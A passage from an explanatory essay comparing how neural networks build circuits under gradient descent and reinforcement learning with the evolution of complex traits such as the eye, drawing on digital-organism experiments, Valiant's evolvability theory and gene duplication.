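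*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) argues that in fine-tuning, models often learn broad concepts that many examples share, rather than something separate from each document. The method breaks down the gradients from individual documents into a small number of common directions. This fits the idea of shared gradients, but a common direction could either strengthen an old circuit or help build a new one.

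### Rewards for the final answer only

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. With mathematics or code, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. An attempt that gets four of five steps right but reaches a wrong answer then gets no reward, just like an attempt that gets every step wrong.

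Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model has a 20 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. It then solves the problem about once in 3,100 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is about 0.5 percent. If the chance per step is 80 percent, about a third of attempts succeed, and 16 attempts almost always include a success.

The average reward here is the product of the five probabilities, so the benefit of improving one step is the product of the other four, as in the chain of weights. If each step succeeds 20 percent of the time, that benefit is 0.0016. At 80 percent, it is 0.41. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward should therefore work much better at combining skills that are already fairly reliable than at building them all at once. Pretraining is less restrictive because it gives the model an error signal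 on every token.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that reinforcement learning mostly favours answers the original model could already produce. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

This can happen if training makes a model more consistent but less varied. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of its attempts, while the trained model always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 5 on average and the trained model solves 80. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves more than 99 on average, while the trained model still solves 80.

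Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in pairs it had not seen and to solve problems that chain more than two functions. Training it to imitate worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

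The two results are easier to reconcile than they may seem. Yuan and colleagues made sure that the model knew the separate functions before the rewards began, and the product calculation predicts success under that condition. Whether a combination counts as new also depends partly on how many attempts the original model gets. If it would find a solution once in a million attempts, the solution is possible in principle, but for most purposes the model can't find it. Yue and colleagues' result shows that reinforcement learning can fail to extend what a model can solve, but not that it always fails to.

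Both studies compare answers and don't trace circuits, so a new combination of skills doesn't necessarily mean that the model has composed circuits. A model that writes out the result of one function can read it back from the text before applying the next, so it may not need a new connection between the two circuits.

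## How the eye and other complex traits evolved

Both kh and Nanda et al. use the eye as their example of a complex structure that arose through small, useful steps. Charles Darwin proposed this explanation in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Biologists have since estimated how long the steps could take, watched complex functions evolve in computer programs, and traced lens proteins back to earlier roles elsewhere in the body.

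### Darwin's answer

Natural selection spreads a change through a population if the organisms that carry it leave more offspring. The eye is hard to explain this way, because a lens seems useless without a retina. Darwin admitted that the idea that natural selection formed the eye seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree".

Darwin answered that natural selection could produce a complex eye, however hard that is to imagine, if several things were true. There had to be a graded series of eyes, from very simple to complex, each useful to its owner. Eyes also had to vary slightly, offspring had to inherit the variations, and some variations had to help an animal when its conditions of life changed. In the first edition he wrote only "if" such a series could be shown to exist. The comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows that by 1869 he had added "as is certainly the case".

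Living animals support him on this point. Some flatworms have little more than a light-sensitive cell with pigment on one side, which is enough to tell roughly where light comes from. Other animals have cups, pinholes or simple lenses. *Helix* snails have a lens that gathers light but is too weak to form an image. These animals show that intermediate eyes can be useful, but since they are not one another's ancestors, they don't show that any lineage went through these stages in order.

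### From a flat patch to a camera eye

Darwin's argument left open how long such a series would take. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated an upper limit for one possible route:

1. The route starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch detects light but gives almost no information about its direction.
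2. The patch sinks into a pit and then a cup. The walls now shade each cell from some directions, so different cells receive light from different parts of the scene.
3. The opening of the cup narrows, which makes the image sharper.
4. A weak lens appears in the opening, becomes round, and grows denser towards its centre until it focuses light sharply. The result resembles the eye of a fish or an octopus.

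The third stage can't continue indefinitely. In a cup 1 millimetre deep with an opening half a millimetre wide, light from a distant point spreads over nearly 30 degrees of the retina. Halving the width of the opening roughly halves the blur but lets in only a quarter of the light. A lens reduces the blur without losing light, and even a very weak lens helps slightly.

Nilsson and Pelger divided the route to the eye into 1,829 changes, each of 1 percent in a single length, width or protein density. They used optics to check that the changes improved vision. If all the changes were increases in one length, it would grow by a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million.

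To convert steps into generations, they used a standard formula for how fast selection changes a trait:

relative change per generation = heritability × selection intensity × relative variation.

They set heritability, the share of a parent's advantage that its offspring inherit on average, at 0.5. They deliberately chose a low value, 0.01, for both relative variation and selection intensity. Suppose the average pit is 100 micrometres deep. Relative variation of 0.01 means that depths typically differ from the average by 1 micrometre. A selection intensity of 0.01 means that the pits of animals that reproduce are deeper than average by only a hundredth of that, or 0.01 micrometres. Their offspring inherit half of this advantage, so the average depth grows by 0.005 micrometres, or 0.005 percent, in one generation.

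At that rate, each 1 percent change takes about 199 generations, and the whole route takes about 364,000. For small animals that reproduce once a year, this is under 400,000 years. This estimate depends on the assumed strength of selection, but even if selection were ten times weaker, the route would take about 3.6 million generations, which is still a short time by the standards of animal evolution.

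A figure caption in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* rightly describes the result as a theoretical model, though it is often called a simulation. The model contains no population of animals, no genes and no random mutations. Nilsson and Pelger chose the route themselves and assumed that selection constantly favours sharper vision. Their calculation therefore doesn't show how likely evolution is to find this route, or whether sharper vision always helps an animal enough to outweigh its drawbacks. It also begins with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain needed to use the image. It does counter the objection that there was not enough time for the eye to evolve, provided that a route of this kind was open.

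The vertebrate eye probably evolved less directly. Its earliest precursor may have been an organ that tracked day and night without forming an image. Researchers have also begun to simulate the evolution of eyes instead of calculating the steps along a fixed path. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) describes simulated animals whose eyes, nervous systems and behaviour evolve together as they navigate, follow objects or distinguish food from poison. In these simulations, different tasks lead to different kinds of eye.

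### Digital organisms

A real lineage leaves too few fossils for anyone to check every step of its evolution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem by using digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions at random. Programs competed for a limited number of places, and those that ran faster made more copies.

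Each population started with 3,600 identical programs. Each program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The only logic instruction available was NAND, so programs had to build the other functions from it. Harder functions, which need more NAND operations, brought larger increases in speed.

| Function | NAND operations needed | Speed multiplied by |
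|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU outputs 1 wherever its two input strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. A program got no reward for EQU if even one of the 32 bits was wrong. But the simpler functions can supply pieces of it. XOR, for example, outputs 1 wherever the inputs differ, so a program that already computes XOR only needs to flip every bit of the result.

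EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards. It evolved in none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU, even though they produced more variants, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the original length.

No single simpler function was an essential stepping stone to EQU. Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations without rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, covering every such combination. EQU evolved in 124 of them (34 percent), and at least once for every combination. That is below the 46 percent when all the functions were rewarded, but the difference could be due to chance.

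Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. None of the 50 populations without those rewards evolved EQU, which supports their reply. But a true success rate of up to about 6 percent would be compatible with that result, so EQU may still be possible without the simpler rewards. They also chose the rewards themselves, so the experiment can't show how often such a convenient series occurs in nature.

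### What happened along the way

Lenski and colleagues had a complete record, so they could follow one successful lineage from the first program onwards. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference to fitness and 18 were harmful.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent and may have survived because a useful mutation soon followed. But the step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code, and one of them then acquired the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so EQU depended on the mutation.

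The rewards explain why the lineage then prospered. Losing NAND halved the program's speed. The next mutation gained EQU, which multiplied speed by 32, but lost AND, which divided it by 4. Going by the rewards alone, the program was then four times as fast as it had been two mutations earlier.

In 5 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of these EQU depended on it. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues compared ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations in which harmful mutations were not allowed. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led to improvements that were otherwise out of reach. Darwin's series of useful grades therefore does not have to hold at every step. A population can get through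 a short harmful stretch if some of the affected organisms survive long enough to produce the next mutation, although no population evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions.

The function was also much easier to build in steps than its finished form suggested. The first program to do EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. But 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions, and only one of the 35 was new in that generation, the others having accumulated earlier.

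Parts can also become indispensable through what biologists call scaffolding. Suppose one part does a job badly by itself. Two more parts each improve the result, and the first part then disappears because the other two can do the job without it. Neither remaining part works alone, even though the system worked at every stage. Builders can make a stone arch in a similar way, by resting the stones on a support and removing it once the arch stands.

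### New uses for old parts

In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one function the parent could perform. The large reward for EQU made up for this, but losing an old function may harm an animal more than the new one helps it. It helps if a part can take on a second job while still doing the first.

Exaptation, the reuse of a trait for a new function, explains how a structure can grow before it is useful for its present function. A very small wing can't lift a bird off the ground, for example, but feathers probably kept the ancestors of birds warm long before any of them flew. Once feathers and limbs were large enough to help a little with gliding or jumping, selection could improve them for flight.

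Darwin described this principle long before it was named in 1982. He pointed to the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps many fish afloat, as evidence that an organ "originally constructed for one purpose" could become an organ for breathing. Darwin Online has the passage and its changes between editions. Biologists now think that an early fish used one gas-filled organ for both breathing and floating. The organ became a swim bladder in one group of descendants and lungs in another.

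The lens of the eye is an especially clear case because its ingredients have other uses. A lens focuses light using crystallins, proteins that stay transparent even when densely packed in cells. *The human crystallin gene families* traces the main human crystallins to two older groups of proteins, one of which includes proteins that protect cells from stress. Members of both groups presumably became lens proteins because they happened to be stable and transparent. One human crystallin still works as a stress protein in the heart and muscles.

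Such a protein can begin to serve in a lens without changing. The cells at the front of the eye only need to make more of it. If the extra protein bends light even slightly in the right direction, selection can favour still larger amounts. This explains part of what Nilsson and Pelger left out when they let a lens appear and grow denser. According to Oakley and Pankey (2008), both lenses and the chemical reactions that turn light into a nerve signal evolved through gene duplication and the reuse of existing components.

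### Gene duplication

When one protein does two jobs, a mutation that makes it better for the lens may make it worse at its original job, and selection will then tend to remove the mutation. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*, calls this an adaptive conflict. A copying error that duplicates the gene can resolve the conflict, because one copy can change while the other works as before. The science writer Carl Zimmer suggests that lens proteins may have needed such a duplication before selection could adapt them much further to the eye.

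Octopus and squid lenses contain S-crystallin, which descends from glutathione S-transferase, an enzyme that helps the body deal with harmful chemicals. The gene for the enzyme duplicated, and the copy used in the lens changed. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant*, found that the octopus lens protein still binds glutathione, the substance the enzyme works with, but has lost almost all of the enzyme's activity. They also identified four mutations from its history that can restore that activity. The lens protein could lose its old function because another gene still produced the working enzyme.

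Repeated duplication can turn one gene into a family. Humans have six gamma-crystallin genes, and *Orthologs at the Base of the Olfactores Clade* traces all six to a single gene that sea squirts also have. Sea squirt larvae use a gene of this kind in a simple light sensor without a lens, so the original gene was probably active near light-sensitive cells before it helped to focus light.

The geneticist Susumu Ohno argued in 1970 that gene duplication drives innovation because the extra copy is free to change. But mutations can also disable the extra copy, and there are far more ways to break a gene than to improve it. If 1,000 possible mutations would disable the copy for every one that would give it a useful new function, and all are equally likely, the useful mutation will come first only about once in a thousand cases.

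Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*. They gave *E. coli* bacteria either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, then put them through several rounds of mutation and selection. As Ohno predicted, bacteria with two copies tolerated mutations better. They also became more varied and acquired combinations of important beneficial mutations earlier. But their fluorescence did not evolve faster, possibly because mutations soon disabled one of the copies. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* concludes that duplication makes innovation possible but does not guarantee it.

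A new gene copy is more likely to survive if it's useful immediately. When a protein does a new job only weakly, a second copy of its gene can double the amount of protein, and selection may keep both copies for that reason alone. When the original gene already does two jobs, each copy can specialize in one. In both cases selection preserves the new copy while it changes, so its survival doesn't depend on a lucky mutation.

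## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

The eye arose without a plan because each stage on the way to it was useful. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* cites the eye to support the more general claim that learning by small changes finds almost only structures whose intermediate stages are each useful. kh contrasts this with mathematics, where someone looking for a definition can start from the theorems it should fit into and search for something that satisfies them, without passing through a series of slightly worse definitions. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can work backwards from a goal in this way.

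kh also guesses that most structures have basically one way into them. The chance of finding a structure would then be the product of the chances of going the right way at each step. If a circuit takes ten steps and training goes the right way 90 percent of the time, about 35 percent of runs will find the circuit. The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues count against a single route, since they could evolve the hardest function whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded. kh does allow for exceptions, such as convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits.

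### Valiant's definition of evolvability

Even when a series of useful steps exists, evolution may not take it in any reasonable time. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treated this as a problem in learning theory. In his model, an organism receives inputs that are each +1 or −1 (for example, whether a cell is making a certain protein) and responds with +1 or −1. An ideal function gives the best response to every combination of inputs. The organism's performance is the average product of its response and the ideal response, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that is right half the time scores 0.

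In each generation of the model, a limited number of variants are tested on a limited number of experiences. If some variants beat the current organism by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the organism stays the same or is replaced by a variant that does about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal function from any starting point, and if the numbers of variants, experiences and generations it needs grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

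Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally common. A monotone conjunction responds "yes" only when every input in some set is on. Suppose the ideal set is inputs 1, 2 and 3. The table shows one possible route:

| Inputs that must be on for a "yes" | Share of wrong responses |
|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 |
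| 1, 2 and 4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1/16 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |

Every step improves performance, although input 4 is irrelevant to the right answer. Valiant points out that adding it helps at first because "no" is usually right and the extra condition makes "no" more common. Once the other three inputs are in place, removing it helps, which makes this a very small case of scaffolding.

Useful steps can also lead to a dead end. If conditions can require an input to be off, an organism might start out saying "yes" only when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all off, when the correct rule is to say "yes" only when all three are on. It is then wrong a quarter of the time. Dropping one of its conditions raises the error to three eighths, while adding irrelevant conditions lowers it towards one eighth, so the organism ends up almost always saying "no". Valiant notes that local search has trouble in such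 cases, and proves that general conjunctions are evolvable if evolution can choose its starting point.

### Parity and Feldman's equivalence

Parity functions can't evolve gradually, because a partly right guess scores no better than a useless one. Valiant shows that to evolve an arbitrary parity, either the number of generations or the population must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. He therefore predicts that biological evolution doesn't depend on evolving such functions. Parities of a few inputs can still evolve in his model, because a population can test every small set of inputs.

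*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, connects this model to learning from averages. In a correlational statistical query, the learner chooses a function of the input and receives the approximate average of that function times the label. Measuring an organism's performance is such a query, with the organism's behaviour as the chosen function. Anything evolvable is therefore learnable from correlational queries. Vitaly Feldman proved the converse in 2008 by designing an evolutionary process that simulates the answers to a learner's queries.

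Abbe and colleagues' lower bound for leap complexity applies to these same queries, and labels enter the gradient of a squared loss in the same form. The core of the comparison with evolution is therefore precise, because if a target has no correlation with anything a learner can try, neither selection on performance nor gradient descent on averages has a signal to follow. However, Feldman's equivalence doesn't exactly cover ordinary SGD, because small batches can reveal more than averages do.

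The equivalence is also weak evidence about how real organisms evolve. Valiant allows any mutation process that a computer could run efficiently, so the evolutionary process that simulates a learner may need mutations unlike any in nature. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) tests the model in simulations. It reports agreement with the known theoretical results and extends the tests to functions that nobody has proved evolvable, such as majority votes.

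What can evolve depends partly on how selection measures performance. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) considers organisms that give graded responses between −1 and 1, with selection based on squared error. In this setting, for a fixed distribution of inputs, any class of functions learnable from general statistical queries is evolvable. Parity still isn't evolvable, because it can't be learned efficiently from such queries.

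The evolutionary process in Feldman's proof resembles gradient descent. Suppose a function *g*, with values between −1 and 1, has a correlation of 0.2 with the difference between the ideal response and the current one. Adding 0.2*g* to the current response lowers the squared error by at least 0.04. As long as a small pool of candidates always contains such a *g*, evolution can keep improving the response until it is close to ideal.

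### Building on earlier targets

Valiant's definition covers a single stage of evolution towards a single target. He suggests that complex structures arise over many stages, a process he calls "evolvable target pursuit". The functions that evolve in one stage become additional inputs for the next, and this can continue to any level of complexity "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial".

An organism that evolves to compute the parity of bits 1 to 4 out of 64 may have to test every set of four bits, up to 635,376 variants. If the environment first rewards the parity of bits 1 and 2, then that of bits 3 and 4, finding each takes at most 2,016 variants. The organism can then combine any two of 66 values, the 64 bits and the two parities, and finding the right pair takes at most another 2,145 variants. The total is about 6,200, a hundredth of the original number.

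This is composition as defined for circuits, and it requires the same condition as the argument about useful parts. Michaud and colleagues found that networks learned a composite parity only when the data also included its simpler parts. Valiant's theory doesn't specify how often an environment, or a body of text, provides such intermediate rewards.

Valiant also suggests that these limits explain why living things are modular. If evolution can build only fairly simple functions in one stage, complex systems must consist of many small pieces. The same reasoning could apply to neural networks, but people wouldn't necessarily be able to separate the pieces. For example, Michaud and colleagues found unrelated skills sharing neurons.

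### Random mutations that average out to a gradient

Valiant's model and gradient descent face similar limits, but they may not take the same steps. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) compares how evolution and gradient descent change a network's weights. Its evolutionary process starts with one network and adds a small random number to each weight. If the loss does not rise, the change is kept. If the loss rises by Δ, the change is kept with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β makes selection stricter.

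An example with two weights shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the loss falls by 3 for each unit increase in weight 1 and by 1 for each unit increase in weight 2. For simplicity, suppose also that each mutation moves each weight up or down by exactly 0.01, and that β is 1.

| Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Change in loss | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 100% |
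| +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 100% |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 98% |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 | 96% |

All four mutations are equally likely. On average, weight 1 rises by 0.00015 per attempt and weight 2 by 0.00005. The ratio is 3 to 1, the same as in the gradient, even though nobody calculated a gradient.

Whitelam and colleagues prove the general result for very small mutations. If σ is the typical size of a change in one weight, the average movement per attempt is βσ²/2 times the downhill gradient, with random noise added. Under the strictest rule, which never keeps a change that raises the loss, the average movement still points downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

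They tested the strict rule on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine curve. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. With larger mutations, the results no longer matched gradient descent. Under the milder rule, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and the connection appeared only in their average.

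The strict rule should make the plateaus in the product models much shorter, since movement no longer slows when the gradient is small. But the rule requires comparing losses exactly. Real organisms have a limited number of experiences, which is why Valiant requires improvements to exceed a margin. The result also concerns a single lineage whose weights change by tiny amounts, and leaves out sex, changes in the number of parts, and competition within a population.

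### Perception before response

The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, compares biological circuits with those in machine learning. He writes that in both fields, credit for performance feeds back to a circuit's components and reshapes them. He asks how similar the resulting circuits are and answers, "Mostly, we do not know."

One of the problems Frank discusses closely resembles the induction circuit. An organism gains little from perceiving something unless it has a matching response, and the response has no input until the organism can perceive. Frank suggests that random networks offer a way to start. In a reservoir network, units have random, fixed connections that form loops, so their activity carries information about recent inputs. Learning changes only how the network uses this activity.

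Frank built a reservoir, a network of 20 randomly connected units, and gave it a signal made of three waves. A simple formula fitted to the activity of just seven units predicted the signal two time units ahead fairly well, although nothing had tuned the connections for this purpose. An organism that already had such a network would need to evolve only a response to its activity. A different response could later use the same activity for something else, which is a form of exaptation.

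Like Frank's account, Nanda and colleagues' explanation of induction heads starts from weak versions of parts that random weights happen to supply. But Frank presents his account as a source of hypotheses, and his simulation shows that such a network can be useful, not that any biological circuit began this way. His account also weakens the idea that circuits are built from neat parts, because the connections of a single reservoir unit may be almost unrelated to what the whole circuit does.

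### Directed steps and blind mutations

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient with the chain rule, shows for every weight at once whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. Mutations are not guided by such information, and selection mostly acts on the whole organism, so a useful mutation can disappear because its carrier also has a harmful one.

The best reply comes from Whitelam and colleagues, who argue that selection follows the gradient on average even though it doesn't judge each weight separately. Buckman makes a similar point about living things in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation is just a far more efficient way to calculate the update. In the formula Nilsson and Pelger used for the eye, a trait also changes faster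 when selection on it is stronger.

Evolution is much less efficient than gradient descent. Under the strict rule, one mutation of the 7,489-parameter network moves it about 0.4σ downhill on average and about 61σ in random directions. Downhill movements add up over time while random ones partly cancel, but even on a constant slope it takes roughly 23,500 attempts for the total downhill movement to match the net random movement. With a billion weights, it takes about 3 billion. Evolution can also stray from the steepest path because some traits vary more than others. In the milder version of the model, doubling the typical mutation in one weight makes that weight move four times as fast.

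Blind mutations also have advantages. If both weights in the two-weight network are exactly zero, gradient descent never moves, while half of all small mutations lower the loss. A large mutation can also reach something useful on the far side of a barrier, where gradient descent would first have to move uphill. The two processes can therefore follow different routes and find different structures. The criticism rules out using the eye to estimate how fast a circuit should form, but gradient descent still needs useful steps, if anything more than evolution does.

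### Survival and a lower loss

Every intermediate animal in the evolution of the eye had to survive and reproduce, but a network can keep training even while it is terrible at its task. A half-formed part that uses energy can harm an animal, whereas a half-formed circuit does almost no harm to a network unless it interferes with the answers or weight decay penalizes it.

In some versions of Valiant's model of evolution, requiring organisms to survive by avoiding large drops in performance doesn't reduce the classes of functions that can evolve, provided that suitable mutations are available. Feldman's result for squared error holds even when performance must never decline. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence with correlational queries to a version of the model in which performance can't drop substantially, and to one in which the target slowly changes.

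Covert, Lenski and colleagues found that digital organisms with a fixed set of possible mutations reached higher fitness when harmful mutations could persist for a while. Gradient descent with small steps and a fixed set of examples lowers the loss at every step, so it can't cross even a shallow dip in performance. Random batches and large steps loosen this restriction because they sometimes let the loss rise. Poor performance doesn't end a network's training as it can end an animal's life, but training often allows less temporary decline in performance than evolution does.

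Networks can also use much smaller benefits than evolution can. In a population, an advantage has to show up in a limited number of births, deaths and experiences. In Valiant's terms, reliably detecting a difference of 0.001 in performance takes on the order of a million experiences. A gradient calculated on a fixed set of examples reflects a benefit of one part in a billion as easily as a large one, apart from rounding errors. More routes should therefore be open to networks, so on this point the criticism supports the route-based explanation.

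### Circuits that grow without a visible use

In the evolution of the eye, a light-sensitive cup was useful even without a lens. But networks trained on a parity task strengthen the relevant weights while the loss stays flat, and a grokking network builds its general circuit when it already gets every training example right. For this reason, Shah, who compared ordinary training to evolution, regarded grokking as an exception.

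A gain may exist without being visible. An eye also changes very little in one generation, and nobody could see the benefit by comparing a few animals. kh writes that "everything is a loss phenomenon", and usually counts the penalty on large weights (weight decay) as part of the loss. On that definition, a more efficient circuit is useful as soon as it allows the weights to shrink, even if accuracy stays the same. This explanation does not cover the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained without weight decay, but a small remaining gradient from the training loss may explain those.

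This reply can be too broad. For small enough steps, gradient descent lowers the loss by definition. If any decrease in loss counts as a use, then every circuit that gradient descent builds forms through a series of useful steps, including the chain of three weights in which no part works alone. The comparison with the eye would then apply to every circuit, so it would not help explain any of them.

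The comparison is informative only if the intermediate stages do a recognizable job, or at least bring enough benefit to shorten the wait considerably. The eye meets that standard, because an animal halfway along Nilsson and Pelger's route already sees much better than one with a flat patch. But in the chain of three weights, the loss hardly changes for most of the wait. Large parities, and parts of an induction circuit that help only together, are more like the chain than the eye. The criticism is therefore right about some circuits, and researchers have to take measurements to find out which.

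The comparison also fails for changes that don't affect loss or fitness. kh doubts that anything interesting happens while a network moves between settings with equally low loss. Evolution seems to make more use of such changes. Valiant's procedure relies on neutral mutations to shorten conjunctions that are too long, and many steps in the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced didn't affect fitness. Gradient descent without noise or a weight penalty stops when the slope is zero, so it can't drift to a better starting point as a population can.

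### Genomes, weights and brains

A weight directly affects what a network computes, whereas a gene affects how a body develops, and that body then learns during its lifetime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that evolution mostly shaped the brain's learning algorithm, including its architecture and reward signals. People choose the corresponding features of an artificial network before training starts. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a brain, and evolution to the engineers' work.

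Buckman defends the opposite comparison, likening gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from its prompt. Evolution and pretraining both learn slowly from vast amounts of experience, and both can lose old abilities when conditions change. People and prompted models can both learn from a few examples. Buckman acknowledges that language models have more parameters than human DNA could specify, and that a model begins a conversation far more capable than a newborn.

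In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online discussion, participants disagree about whether comparing neural networks with evolution or with the brain predicts more. One argues for the brain, partly because ideas about brains have inspired features of neural networks, such as the layers that scan images for local patterns. Another replies that evolution basically follows a gradient, while brains might not use gradients at all. The first participant thinks brains probably do something equivalent. How the brain assigns credit to its connections is an open question, so the brain comparison is also incomplete.

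Evolution and gradient descent differ in which changes are simple to make. A mutation that alters a protein can set off millions of successive events in a growing body, with little burden on the organism. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and gradient descent adjusts computations that already fit into those layers. So two designs that are one mutation apart may have no counterparts that are close together in weight space.

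The comparison fails for gene duplication, which copies a working gene in a single event. Gradient descent has no step that copies a trained circuit into another layer. The closest equivalents are similar circuits that form separately from different random weights, or one circuit that serves several purposes until training divides them among separate circuits. We can therefore learn less about networks from lens proteins that gained new roles after duplication than from the general idea of exaptation.

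Learning in a brain is probably a closer comparison than evolution for the details of how training works, because changing a connection directly alters a computation in both cases. Evolution remains helpful for the narrower question of whether complex structures can arise from useful steps. Lenski and colleagues could save every ancestor, reverse a mutation and rerun the experiment with different rewards. Researchers can do something similar with network checkpoints, but not with a human brain.

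### Only the circuits that training found

Even if none of these differences mattered, the evolution of the eye would show only that a route of useful steps can exist. Researchers study the circuits they find in trained networks, which are a biased sample of all the circuits a network could contain.

Suppose a network could contain 100,000 circuits of similar size, and only 1 percent of them have a series of useful steps leading to them. Suppose also that training produces half of these, but only one in a thousand of the others.

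| | Possible circuits | Circuits that training finds |
|---|---|---|
| With a useful route | 1,000 | 500 |
| Without a useful route | 99,000 | 99 |

About 83 percent of the circuits found by training have a useful route, but almost no possible circuits do. Someone who looked only at trained networks would greatly overestimate how common such routes are among all possible circuits.

kh's claim survives this objection, because it is a claim about the circuits found in practice, and in this example it is true. But testing it requires knowing about the circuits that training missed. It also requires evidence that the supposed route was the one training took. Given any finished circuit, an imaginative researcher can usually think of earlier versions that might have been useful, and biologists face the same temptation with traits. As one participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power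 apart from doom?* says of the whole analogy, fitting it to known facts afterwards is weak evidence that it can predict anything.

The best reply comes from experiments in which researchers know the target and control whether intermediate steps are rewarded. The digital organisms evolved the hardest function only when simpler functions were rewarded, and learning the composite parity task of Michaud and colleagues likewise depended on training on its parts. These experiments include the failures that a catalogue of circuits leaves out, and they support the claim that useful steps make a large difference. But their tasks are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate what share of a language model's circuits formed this way.

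### What the analogy is still good for

The evolution of the eye is still a good answer to the argument that a circuit is too complex to have formed without a search for the whole circuit. If useful intermediate stages exist, the improbability of getting every part right at once is irrelevant. According to Valiant's theory, however, neither evolution nor gradient-based learning can make progress where no small change correlates with success.

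The analogy is also a good source of experiments. Biology suggests looking for parts that changed function, temporary parts that later disappeared, and early versions that were useful in a different way. The work with digital organisms suggests a way to test whether a supposed intermediate step was necessary, which is to remove the reward for that step and see whether the final structure still appears. Yin and Steinhardt proposed a similar experiment for language models, suppressing induction heads during training.

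The comparison with evolution can't replace those experiments. We can't learn from the evolution of the eye whether a particular attention head was useful before its partner formed, or how long the circuit should have taken to develop. An analysis of the network's own gradients, like that of Rofin and colleagues, is far more useful for answering those questions.

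## Networks found by sampling, pruning and artificial evolution

A network's gradients show which changes training reinforced, but not whether a method without gradients would have produced a similar network. If drawing weights at random gave much the same result, the series of useful steps in training would matter less than how much of weight space each solution occupies. Researchers have compared trained networks with randomly drawn ones, with small subnetworks cut out of larger ones, and with networks that people bred on a website.

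### Drawing weights until a network fits

The simplest alternative to training is guess and check, which draws every weight at random and repeats until the network gets all the training examples right. The chance that it ends with a particular solution depends only on volume, the share of random draws that produce each solution. Suppose only two sets of answers agree with the training examples, and random weights produce the first once in 10 billion draws and the second once in 10 trillion. Guess and check then ends with the first about 99.9 percent of the time, although no draw builds on an earlier one.

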